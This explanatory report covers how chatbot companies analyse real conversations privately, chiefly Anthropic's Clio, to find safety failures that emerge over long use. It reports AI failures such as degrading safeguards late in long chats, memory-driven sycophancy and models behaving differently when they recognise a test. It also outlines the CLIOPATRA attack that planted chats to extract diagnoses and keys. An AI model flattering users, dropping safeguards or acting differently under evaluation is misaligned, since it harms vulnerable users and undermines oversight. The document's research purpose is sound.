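# Privacy-preserving analysis of real chatbot conversations to find safety failures in long use

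## Why some chatbot failures show up only in long, real use

Privacy-preserving analysis lets companies that run AI chatbots study how people use them without staff reading what any one person wrote. A program, usually a language model like the one that writes the chatbot's replies, labels or summarises each conversation, and staff see only counts and general descriptions. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a system called Clio that summarises conversations in this way. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has estimated how many of its users show signs of a crisis or of emotional reliance on the chatbot.

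Analyzing real conversations matters for safety because a tester who types one question into a new chat will miss some failures. They appear later, such as at message 150, in the fourth conversation of a user's bad week, or after the product has accumulated information about the user. It is not obvious that a method designed to hide individual users can find these failures.

### Many turns, many conversations, memory

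A long-interaction failure is unsafe behaviour that appears only after many turns (a turn is one message and its reply), across many conversations, or once the system has adapted to a user. Three invented cases show how different these failures can look.

A woman mentions early in a conversation that she has been skipping meals and fainting, and the chatbot urges her to see a doctor. The conversation moves on to recipes, exercise and a wedding she is dreading. A hundred messages later, she asks for a meal plan with hardly any food, and the chatbot writes one. The whole failure is contained in a single long transcript.

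A man tells a chatbot on Monday that he has lost his job and can't see the point of going on. On Thursday he opens a new conversation and asks how many of his sleeping tablets he can take at once. Anyone who saw only Thursday's conversation would think he was asking an ordinary question about dosage.

The last case involves memory, a feature that carries information about a user into later conversations. A chatbot has stored a note that its user is a gifted cook who dislikes negativity. Months later, she asks whether to put her pension into a restaurant. The chatbot congratulates her, though it would have gone through the risks if it hadn't stored the note. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

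In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August after reports of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It explained that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might refer a user to a crisis line the first time they talk about ending their life, yet much later in a long exchange give a reply that its safeguards should have prevented. A company has little reason to invent a weakness like this, so the statement is good evidence that the problem exists, but OpenAI didn't report how often it occurs or how long a conversation must be before it starts. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured a similar decline in three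 openly downloadable models. The models' share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% about fifty exchanges later, though the study tested only two harmful requests and had a second model press each one persistently.

To address the second form of failure, OpenAI said in its August 2025 statement that it was researching ways to keep ChatGPT's behaviour robust across conversations, so that a person who expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later started another would still get an appropriate response. This research led to "safety summaries", which OpenAI introduced in May 2026 in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. A model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and the system keeps them for a limited time. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI distinguishes these notes from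 general memory.

In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains were 39% and 52% on the model that was then ChatGPT's default. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so the gains are hard to interpret. If the share of safe responses rose by 50%, it must have started at two thirds or lower, since it can't exceed 100%. OpenAI built these hard cases to imitate high-risk situations, so the figure does not apply to ordinary use. It still suggests considerable room for failure in the situations that the 2025 statement described.

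The evidence on memory comes from outside the companies. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, recruited 38 US college students, who each sent about 90 everyday questions to a study chatbot over two weeks. The researchers then asked five language models for personal advice, with and without material from each student's history, and had another model judge whether the answers were too agreeable. Adding a memory profile, a condensed description of the user, raised this kind of sycophancy by 45% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. Meta's Llama 4 Scout became 25% more sycophantic with the raw conversations but showed no significant change with the profile. Memory therefore does not always make a model more sycophantic, and a result for one model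 is weak evidence about another.

Harmless memories can also weaken refusals. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compared the same chatbot models with and without memory and found that, in most categories of harm, harmful requests succeeded more often against the versions with memory, even though nobody had planted anything malicious in the stored notes. Safety fell most in systems that retrieved detailed episodes from a user's past and least in one that stored more abstract notes.

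### What testing before release can reach

Developers test their models before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual methods, including benchmarks, which compare models' scores on a fixed set of tasks, and red-teaming, in which people or automated systems act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. Companies and governments rely partly on such results when deciding about releases. The report also warns that test conditions differ from real use to varying degrees, and that models are increasingly likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it.

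Testers also check long conversations. In a post on protecting users' well-being, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests that involved clear risk. It tested longer exchanges separately because a model's behaviour sometimes changes as the user shares more context. In July 2026, Anthropic again reported single-turn and multi-turn results separately for Claude Opus 5. But in large-scale tests, another language model normally writes the user's side of the conversation.

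*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test 18 chatbots with simulated teenagers. The researchers worked with twelve clinicians to develop 106 starting scenarios about people aged 13 to 17, on matters such as self-harm, medication and attachment to the chatbot, and expanded them into 983 variants. A language model played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges, and a second model scored the transcripts against 22 safety criteria. In about half of the 32,555 conversations, the chatbot had no added instruction, and the failure rate was 43.3%. In the rest, an instruction told the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that safety came first, and the failure rate was 24.9%. With the instruction, failures fell from 54% to 15% for emotional dependence but stayed at 52% for indirect signs of suicide risk.

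Simulation can show how different replies to the same chatbot refusal change what follows, whereas a record of real use contains only the reply the user gave. When a chatbot refused a request, Mock and colleagues copied the conversation and continued one copy with a simulated teenager who accepted the refusal and another with one who pushed back. Without the added instruction, pushing back raised the failure rate by 11.8 percentage points on mental-health diagnosis and by 11.9 on help with substance misuse.

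A drawback of simulated users is that they may not behave like real ones. For *VERA-MH*, a test of chatbots in mental-health conversations, four clinicians compared candidate simulators and rated the chosen one "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. But Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) see no clear gold standard for realism. They note that clinicians probably know talk-therapy transcripts best, and that people are much more direct with chatbots than with therapists, so the ratings may not show how closely the simulator resembles real chatbot users.

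Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, add that judging dialogues one at a time can miss patterns visible only across a whole collection. They took about 1,000 real multi-turn conversations, had seven simulated users attempt the same tasks, and compared the two sets. The real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. A simulated user running on GPT-4o-mini wrote 418 in the same number of turns, and one running on GPT-5.2, with a persona suited to the task, wrote 2,102. Simulated users also told the chatbot more about themselves, expressed joy more often and gave much more positive feedback. Real people leave out context and make mistakes, which is a large part of why they are hard to serve safely. A simulator that Microsoft had trained on real user messages came closer to real users on most measures, but it wrote too little (90 words) and was poor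 at judging when to end a conversation.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on a standard set of 165 tasks that developers normally run with simulated users. The simulators were too cooperative and lacked realistic frustration, so the chatbots succeeded more often with them than with people.

Better simulators may close some of this gap, but some features of real use are harder to simulate. Mock and colleagues say that 20 exchanges do not capture long-term use, and no teenager checked the simulated replies. A simulated user doesn't have a month of earlier conversations unless someone writes them, and has no real job to quit on the chatbot's advice. It also acts out a situation that a tester has already thought of, so the test will rarely include a failure that nobody has imagined.

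### Terms for measuring real use

Ecological validity is how closely a study's conditions match those of real use. The teenager study, though careful, scores low on it. Jain and colleagues' study scores higher because participants asked their own questions, but they were paid students using a purpose-built website that kept everything in one continuous conversation. Production traffic, the conversations real users have with a released system, scores highest. It also contains the long conversations, whereas Jain and colleagues note that interactions in WildChat, a widely used public collection of real chats, average only 2.5 turns.

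A large chatbot has too many conversations for people to read them all, whether or not they should. Companies therefore use a classifier, a model that assigns a label or score to a message or conversation. The classifier is often a language model with a written rubric. Companies want to know prevalence, the true share of conversations, messages or users that show a given pattern, but the share that the classifier flags can differ from it.

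Suppose 200 of 10,000 conversations contain harmful advice, a prevalence of 2%. The classifier flags 250 conversations, and 150 of those do contain it. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, is 150 out of 250, or 60%. Its recall, the share of real cases that it flagged, is 150 out of 200, or 75%. The company would report a prevalence of 2.5%, which looks close to the truth, but readers couldn't tell from that figure that 100 of the flags were wrong and 50 real cases were missed. Here the two kinds of error partly offset each other. With rarer patterns they often don't, which matters for OpenAI's estimates of crisis signs in ChatGPT.

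There are two common ways to protect the people in such data, and they leave very different things behind. De-identification removes names and other identifying details from individual records, which remain individual records. Aggregation means reporting only counts or summaries over many people, never single records. An invented example:

- De-identified record: "[Name removed], 14 March, asked how to hide a bank account from her husband, who checks her phone."
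- Aggregated result: "In March, 0.4% of conversations were about hiding money from a partner."

The husband might recognise the first line. He would not recognise the second, but it leaves out the order of events, so nobody can use it to find the message where the advice went wrong.

### Privacy, classifiers and timing

The simplest way to protect privacy is single-transcript analysis, which rates each conversation without linking it to the same user's other conversations. It could catch the starvation plan in the first invented case, but it could not connect the man's Thursday question with what he wrote on Monday. It would probably rate the restaurant advice as ordinary enthusiasm, because the note that caused it came from an earlier conversation. To see these failures, an analyst has to join up one person's conversations over weeks, which creates the kind of personal history that the privacy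 method is meant to avoid. Asking for consent gets around this problem but limits the scale. More than 500 people filled in the screening survey for Jain and colleagues, and the analysis uses data from 38.

Aggregated results also depend on the accuracy of the classifier that produces them. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT had sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was. Mock and colleagues checked their automated judge against clinicians and found that it matched the majority view on 91% of 612 points, but most of those points concerned whether a criterion applied. On the 58 points where the judge graded an actual reply, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These were short, simulated conversations that clinicians could read in full. Checking a classifier on production traffic also requires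 human readers. Recall is harder to check than precision because someone has to read conversations that the classifier did not flag, and strong privacy rules make that difficult.

Production traffic exists only after a system is released, so a failure found there has already happened to someone. Fixing it takes more time. OpenAI described the gap between separate chats in August 2025 and announced its safety summaries almost nine months later, while ChatGPT remained in use.

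## Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising conversations without people reading them

Anthropic built Clio (from "Claude insights and observations") to study production traffic without its staff reading it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system in which Claude answers questions about each conversation, an algorithm groups similar answers, and Claude writes a label for each group. The aim was to find uses and risks that nobody had thought to look for, which tests with simulated users rarely do. But Clio's standard question is what a conversation is about, so it can miss long-interaction failures, in which the chatbot's behaviour changes, often while the subject stays the same.

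### From a transcript to a point on a map

Clio first extracts facets from each conversation in a sample. Ordinary code can extract some of these, such as the number of turns. For facets that require reading, Clio gives Claude the transcript and a question, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The 2024 version used Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, with instructions that limited open-ended answers to two sentences and prohibited names and other proper nouns.

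Clio then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that a separate language model computes from the text. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, so the embedding of "plan a wedding menu" is closer to that of "suggest dishes for a reception" than to that of "fix a memory leak".

The k-means algorithm divides these positions into k clusters. It places k centre points, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. k increases with the sample size and can reach many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues keep the exact values of k secret because people running a coordinated abuse campaign could use them to work out how much traffic would go unnoticed.

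A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a two-sentence description of each cluster and a name of at most ten words. It receives 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 of the nearest ones outside it, so that it can describe what sets the cluster apart.

Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Claude also arranges them in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories for groups of about 40 similar clusters, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to the best-fitting category and renames the categories to match their contents. Clio repeats this until the top level has only a few dozen categories. Analysts can explore the result as a tree or a two-dimensional map, and can colour the clusters by another facet, such as language or the share of refusals. Clio applies four privacy measures throughout the process, ranging from the ban on names to the removal of small clusters.

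### A 120-turn conversation in Clio

Suppose the conversation in the first invented case, the woman who had been skipping meals, is 120 turns long. The chatbot urges her to see a doctor at turn 8 and writes the starvation plan at turn 108. In between, they discuss recipes, exercise and the wedding. The last dozen turns are about a shopping list.

The model might summarise the user's overall request as help with meals and exercise before a wedding. Clio would group that summary with similar ones in a cluster named something like "Create diet and fitness plans for upcoming events", under a top-level category for health advice. The summary is accurate, but it omits the warning at turn 8 and the meal plan at turn 108, so an analyst could not see the failure.

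When Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's summaries by hand, they found that in long conversations on several topics the model sometimes left out some of the user's requests, but typically kept the more harmful ones. If a user asked for a starvation diet late in a long conversation, the summary might therefore mention it, and Clio might group the conversation with others about extreme dieting. An analyst would then learn that people ask for such diets, but not that the chatbot had given good advice a hundred turns earlier and then contradicted it.

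Facets can ask about more than topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?" as an example of a question that researchers can write. The correct answer for this conversation is yes, because the chatbot pushed back in turn 8. The conversation would therefore count as one with pushback, even though it failed. To record the change, a facet has to ask about the order of events, as the last question in this table does. The answers in the table are invented.

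| Question | Answer for the 120-turn conversation |
|---|---|
| What is the user's overall request? | Help with meals and exercise before a wedding |
| How many turns are there? | 120 |
| Does the assistant push back at any point? | Yes |
| If the user mentions a danger to their health, does the assistant later give help that increases it? (no danger mentioned / no / yes / unclear) | Yes |

An analyst could use the answers to that last question to compare conversations of 5, 50 and 100 turns and see whether the share of failures rises with length. The question needs the "no danger mentioned" option because, as Anthropic warns in the same appendix, Claude will find a problem in every conversation if it has no way to report that there isn't one.

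Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used Clio to ask how conversations unfold, for example whether users supplied context gradually and whether they tried to recover when something went wrong. The Stanford team tested each question on ten public conversations from WildChat. Claude's answers at first matched the researchers' own only 56% of the time, so the team rewrote the questions until the two agreed on every test conversation. This agreement is weak evidence that the questions work on new conversations, because the team had tuned them to those ten. It is weaker still for long conversations, because those in WildChat are so short. Even in the Claude traffic the team later studied, conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged only 12.4 turns.

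### Which conversations enter, and at what cost

For general usage figures, Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations at random, which gave long and short ones equal weight, and gave Clio each transcript up to its latest turn. To compare languages, they sampled individual replies at random, kept only the latest sampled reply from each conversation, and gave Clio the transcript up to that reply.

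Sampling by reply brings in more long conversations, but it can leave out their endings. A single reply drawn from the woman's conversation would have a 13 in 120 chance, or about 11%, of coming from turn 108 or later. If it came from an earlier turn, Clio would receive a transcript that ended before the failure.

Both methods analyse one transcript at a time, so Clio would not connect the man's Monday and Thursday conversations even if the sample included both. In August 2026, Anthropic still said that longitudinal research, which follows the same users over time, would require it to reconsider its privacy analysis. It is also unclear whether the model that answers the facet questions would be given a stored memory note. Tamkin and colleagues write that data inserted into a conversation, such as system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model), gets special handling, but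 they do not explain what that involves.

The results published in 2024 cover only the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website. They leave out Team and Enterprise customers and all traffic through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products. A companion app built on Claude would send its conversations through the API, so these results would not have included its failures, even though such apps invite long and personal use.

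Cost is not a serious obstacle to analysing long conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, including $45 for extracting the facets. They assumed one summary per conversation and an average conversation length of 1,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. If the woman's 120 turns averaged 400 tokens each, her transcript would be 48,000 tokens. At the same prices, asking one question about it would cost about 1.2 cents, and asking that question about 100,000 such transcripts would cost about $1,200.

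### Tests of Clio's accuracy

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole pipeline on synthetic conversations whose topics they already knew. They chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower subjects within them, write opening messages in 15 languages and continue the conversations, which produced 19,476 transcripts. Clio summarised and clustered these without access to the correct topics, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the transcripts in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a separate set of 19,488 transcripts about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to overlap between categories and part to Claude's evasiveness about such material.

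This is good evidence that Clio can measure how much traffic concerns each broad topic, but weak evidence about long conversations, because each transcript was generated from one prompt on one subject. The paper describes varying the length of the prompts but not the number of turns. A summariser that ignored everything after the first message might have scored almost as well.

Human reviewers also compared Claude's summaries with 200 real conversations, half chosen at random and half chosen because Anthropic's safety tools had flagged the last turn. They judged the summaries accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. The errors came mainly from long conversations on several topics, but the paper does not report accuracy by length, so the error rate for a 120-turn conversation is unknown. Reviewers also found that about 3% of the conversations in an average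 cluster did not clearly belong there.

Anthropic wrote in its 2026 appendix that the original tests covered questions about a conversation's topic, and that nobody should cite them in support of clusters about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. Whether Claude contradicted its own earlier advice is a question about its behaviour, so the 94% from those tests is not evidence that the answers are reliable.

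Anthropic also gave reasons to expect cluster names to overstate problems. The instructions for writing them encourage Claude to describe harm clearly, and Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor. For example, it may label a cluster of conversations in which it agreed with the user "uncritical sycophancy". These tendencies favour recall over precision, so the labels are useful for finding possible failures but unreliable for counting them. Clusters also change between runs on the same data. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with multiple-choice questions, then using open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains.

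Multiple-choice answers can also be wrong. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its post on a pilot with outside researchers that a badly phrased question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

### Research runs and safety runs

Clio has two modes that protect users' privacy to different degrees. In research runs, Clio removes clusters that come from too few users or conversations, and Claude audits the remaining descriptions for private details. Staff see only the clusters that pass both checks. According to Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, safety work uses "a different version of Clio".

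Safety runs drop both the minimum cluster sizes and the audit, and staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic limits access to a small number of authorised people. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team, which enforces the company's rules, can read flagged conversations. Safety runs also include some API traffic, though both modes exclude organisations whose data Anthropic has agreed not to retain.

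Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the blog post that accompanied the paper, describes a safety run in late September 2024 that exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but Clio grouped the conversations because they were so similar. Tamkin and colleagues describe two other cases. In one, accounts used an identical complex prompt for sexual role-play, and in the other, people resold access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases, but it does not act automatically on clusters alone.

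Staff also used Clio to watch for unexpected problems at uncertain times, such as before the 2024 US elections. Claude checked whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, and Clio clustered the ones that did. The same kind of check could select conversations that mention self-harm, and simple code could select those with more than 50 turns.

Safety runs have an advantage in finding long-interaction failures. An authorised reviewer could read the woman's transcript and compare turn 8 with turn 108, and could in principle use a link to the account to get from the man's Thursday conversation to Monday's. But the investigations that Tamkin and colleagues describe all looked for people misusing Claude, and none looked for Claude failing a user over a long conversation.

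Anthropic's Safeguards team can receive information from research runs only as aggregated results. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that when such a run reveals breaches of its rules, it passes the clusters to this team. A cluster of harmful replies to vulnerable users could alert the team to a problem but would not identify those users.

### Checking other classifiers with Clio

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for mistakes in the classifiers that Anthropic already had for flagging conversations that break its rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 500,000 random Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024 on a scale of concern from 1 (harmless) to 5 (needs immediate review). The researchers then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged, and found a correlation of 0.71.

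Some clusters had high concern scores but few flags from the classifiers, which suggested that the classifiers had missed harmful conversations. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Other clusters had low concern scores but many flags, which suggested false positives. These included job seekers asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking about security, and players of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons discussing the combat statistics of monsters.

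This comparison used a model's scores as the ground truth. The justification was that Claude's scores and human ratings ranked the same 200 conversations as before in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.84). That supports using the scores to compare clusters, but it does not show that the scores are right about kinds of harm that are rare among those 200 conversations, and failures in long interactions are probably rare there.

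If the classifiers and the scoring model both miss a harm, its cluster scores low on both measures, which counts as agreement. Averaging can also hide rare harms. A cluster of 1,000 diet conversations that contains three starvation plans will look harmless on both measures, so nobody will have a reason to examine it.

The scoring scale is also a problem because its example for level 4 is a conversation involving potential self-harm or harmful ideation, whatever the chatbot replied. If Claude supports one suicidal user well and gives dangerous information to another, both conversations could score 4. Finding the chatbot's failures requires a question about its reply.

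### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent, because pipeline errors or deliberate evasion could hide it. If no cluster about contradicted medical advice appears, analysts can conclude very little from that. The authors recommend treating Clio's results as leads and confirming them by other means before making decisions.

They also write that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even when the consequences are serious. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a failure like the woman's, a sample of a million would include about 100. In *Clio*, his summary of the paper and an interview with its team, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) reported a goal of at least 1,000 users behind every cluster. Under that rule, even a perfect facet would need a sample of about ten million conversations for the failure to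 form its own cluster. The paper gives no minimum, and its cost estimate assumes clusters of 100 conversations, so the real threshold may have been lower. According to Anthropic's later guidance, Clio merges some undersized clusters with others, so the failure might be counted under a different description.

Clio cannot establish what a user intends, either. Tamkin and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who disguise misuse or spread it over several requests, but the limitation also applies to vulnerable users, such as the man who asked about his sleeping tablets.

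Clio has no information about what happens after a chat. A user given a dangerous meal plan might follow it or ignore it. A count of dangerous replies therefore measures how often users were exposed to risk. Estimating how many came to harm would require other evidence, such as surveys or interviews.

### What has changed since 2024

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights, though Shao and colleagues still use the name Clio. Published analyses now extend beyond the consumer website. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported on a million conversations sampled from Claude.ai and the API. A June report by Anthropic (2026) also included Cowork, a product in which Claude carries out tasks for the user, and used a sample large enough to show patterns by the hour. Clio originally did not support analysis by location, but the data Shao and colleagues received cover 153 countries.

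Anthropic has also analysed more than the topics of conversations. For a January report on the economic effects of AI, it asked Claude fixed questions about each transcript, including how much autonomy the user had given Claude and whether Claude had succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). It has searched 1.5 million conversations for disempowering patterns, which required judgements about how Claude affected users. Analysts can now use some account information too. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, Anthropic's March report was its first to compare conversations by how long the user had been on the platform, and people who had used Claude for at least six months had more success. This comparison does not link one person's conversations, but the same method could show whether unsafe replies are more common among long-standing users.

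Some labels can now be checked without relying on another model. Anthropic compared its classifier's labels for coding sessions with telemetry, the software's automatic record of what happened. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes. No comparable check exists for advice, because no log records whether, for example, a meal plan was dangerous.

Anthropic also plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, so that the descriptions it releases reveal less about the tools people use. In any given sample, a higher minimum will make a rare failure less likely to appear as its own cluster.

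## How strong Clio's privacy protection is, and what a mathematical guarantee costs

A higher minimum number of users per cluster would strengthen one of Clio's four safeguards. The safeguards apply in full only to research runs. Anthropic has tested them, but nobody has proved that they always hold, and in 2026 researchers published an attack that got past all four in a copy of the system. A rival method from Google has a mathematical proof, but it loses detail, especially about rare failures and the people who talk to a chatbot most.

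### Four layers and an audit

Tamkin and colleagues count as private anything that could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. Clio has four layers of protection against releasing such information: the ban on names in conversation summaries, the minimum cluster sizes, an instruction to leave private details out of cluster descriptions, and Claude's final audit of those descriptions.

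Suppose the woman who asked for the starvation plan also named her town and the shop that was altering her wedding dress. The summary should omit both. If it kept the shop's name, the cluster description would probably still leave it out, because the other summaries in the cluster wouldn't mention that shop. If the description included the name too, the audit would be the last chance to catch it.

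The auditor scores a text from 1 (it could single out an individual) to 5 (it contains nothing identifying). A score of 3 means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, and anything below 3 fails. Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations failed, compared with about 1.5% of Claude's summaries of them. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

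The team also tested the auditor on 1,237 cluster descriptions, after inserting fictional private details into about half of them. It classified 98% correctly, so it is good at spotting the kinds of details the team thought to insert.

The audit provides weaker evidence about rare leaks. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in Tamkin and colleagues' cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would make only 50 clusters, and finding no leak in 50 clusters is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%. Their table of experiments lists 25,000 conversations for this test, which would lower the limit to about 1%. Anthropic tells users that its testing has validated that research results contain no identifiable private information, a firmer claim than this test alone can support.

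Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio's privacy layers might fail together. Claude models do the summarising, describing and auditing, so they may all miss the same private details. Suppose each of these three steps lets through 15% of private details, roughly the share that survived summarising in the audit. If their mistakes were independent, about 0.3% would get through all three. But a phrase like "the only midwife on the island" can identify someone without naming them, and if no Claude model recognises it as identifying, it will get through every time.

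The other risk they acknowledge is to group privacy, because an aggregated result can expose a community without identifying any of its members. A cluster called "Hide gambling debts from the elders of a small religious community" would cast suspicion on everyone in that community. Raising the minimum cluster size would not help, since a larger cluster would make the suspicion more credible.

Tamkin and colleagues did not use a formal guarantee because Clio produces rich written descriptions. They mention differential privacy and k-anonymity, a rule under which each person's released record must look the same as those of at least k − 1 others. Such rules suit tables, where one conversation changes a count by exactly one, but there is no obvious measure of how much one conversation changes a two-sentence description. The team therefore relies on repeated audits and plans to move Clio to newer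 Claude models as they appear. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) object that this kind of protection depends on how a particular language model behaves and may not hold if the model changes.

### An attack on a copy of Clio

The most direct test of the four layers is *CLIOPATRA* (2026). Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz built a local copy of Clio from the published instructions rather than attacking Anthropic's live system. They gave it 1,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection and added invented medical chats as targets.

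The assumed attacker is an outsider who can open accounts, send chats and read the cluster descriptions that a company publishes. The attacker already knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, as a friend or former partner might, and wants to learn the diagnosis. The attacker also knows which models the system uses, its minimum cluster size and a list of 47 possible diseases. The attacker sends in their own chats to try to influence the description of whichever cluster contains the target's chat.

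A language model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone named the right disease for 22% of targets. The 65% success rate in the paper's abstract is for a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen, Alibaba's family of openly available models. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written the instructions, the attacker was confident about 17 of 100 targets and right about all 17.

The attack also weakened as the data grew. In a version where the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of diagnoses extracted with confidence from the Claude-based copy fell from 26% with 1,000 chats to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Anthropic's published studies have used samples of a million, a size the researchers did not test. The 2% figure is imprecise because it represents only two of 100 targets, but a privacy system is supposed to protect everyone in the data.

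The experiments also show where the layers failed. Claude 3 Haiku, the model that originally wrote Clio's summaries, left the disease in 49% of them and the age in 22%. Across all four model families, the attacker correctly extracted a disease from 163 cluster descriptions. The automated auditor passed all of them and gave more than half the top score, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that the symptoms were generic.

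The auditor's judgment was reasonable by its own scale, because "a man of 47 with lung cancer" fits a great many people and a stranger could not identify one from it. But this attacker already knows who the man is and needs to learn only that he has lung cancer. The audit measures whether a description identifies somebody, not whether it tells an acquaintance something new.

Clio's instructions ban names and contact details but do not mention age or illness. Annamalai and colleagues argue that Tamkin and colleagues still promise a broader kind of privacy. They also repeated the attack on invented programming chats that contained a secret access key, and recovered the key from 56 of 100. Those chats asked the chatbot to reproduce the key unchanged, which probably made the key more likely to survive summarising.

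In practice, the target's chat would also have to be in the sample. If a company analyses one conversation in 100, an attacker can't reach 99 of every 100 targets in that run. Annamalai and colleagues accept that the main obstacle to attacking the real system is inserting enough chats, potentially millions, but they cite an Anthropic threat report from September 2026 as evidence that malicious actors already operate at that scale.

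When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic commented on how feasible their assumed attacker was and acknowledged the general risk. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive details and tighter limits on access to Clio. In August 2026, it also reported on an outside privacy audit it had commissioned for its pilot with external researchers. Annamalai and colleagues quote a passage saying that the auditors "were unable to reidentify any users".

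Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, who knows a study's design and plants chats to expose a particular person. Both findings can be true, because the audit and the attack assumed different adversaries. Peter Kairouz, one of the three researchers behind the attack, also co-wrote *Urania* and so has an interest in the case for formal guarantees. That is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the attack, especially on samples as large as Anthropic's.

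### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's data can change a published result only slightly. It applies to any method, M, that involves some randomness. Take two collections of conversations, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains a single extra conversation. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

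Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The left side is the probability that one collection gives a result in E, and the right side is an upper limit based on the same probability for the other collection. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, a result can be at most 1.1 times as likely with the extra conversation as without it, and at ε = 1 at most 2.7 times. The δ (delta) adds a small margin to this limit, often around 1 in 100,000.

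Suppose that without the woman's conversation, a report would have a 10% chance of mentioning dangerous diets. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, including it could raise that chance to at most 27%, so someone who reads the report can't infer much about whether she is in the data. This limit holds whatever the reader already knows about her and whichever chats the reader has planted, and it doesn't depend on a language model following its instructions.

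Adding random noise to a count is the simplest way to achieve this. Suppose the true count is c without her conversation and c + 1 with it. The noise comes from the discrete Laplace distribution, in which each step further from zero is less likely by a factor of e^ε. The probability of publishing n is proportional to e^(−ε|n − c|) without her and e^(−ε|n − c − 1|) with her. The distances from n to c and c + 1 differ by exactly one, so the two probabilities differ by a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires. At ε = 1, the published count is within 3 of the true count about 97% of the time.

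Privacy losses add up across the results a system like Clio publishes, so two results with ε = 1 each give a total of ε = 2. Further processing of a result that is already private adds no loss, so a language model can rewrite a noisy table any number of times.

Differential privacy doesn't protect group privacy. It hides whether a particular conversation is in the data, but a fact about a whole community doesn't depend on any single one.

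### Urania, a private alternative

Urania keeps Clio's general plan but adds noise wherever information about individual conversations could reach the output. It summarises and embeds conversations as Clio does, but chooses the cluster centres with a private version of k-means that adds noise to the calculation.

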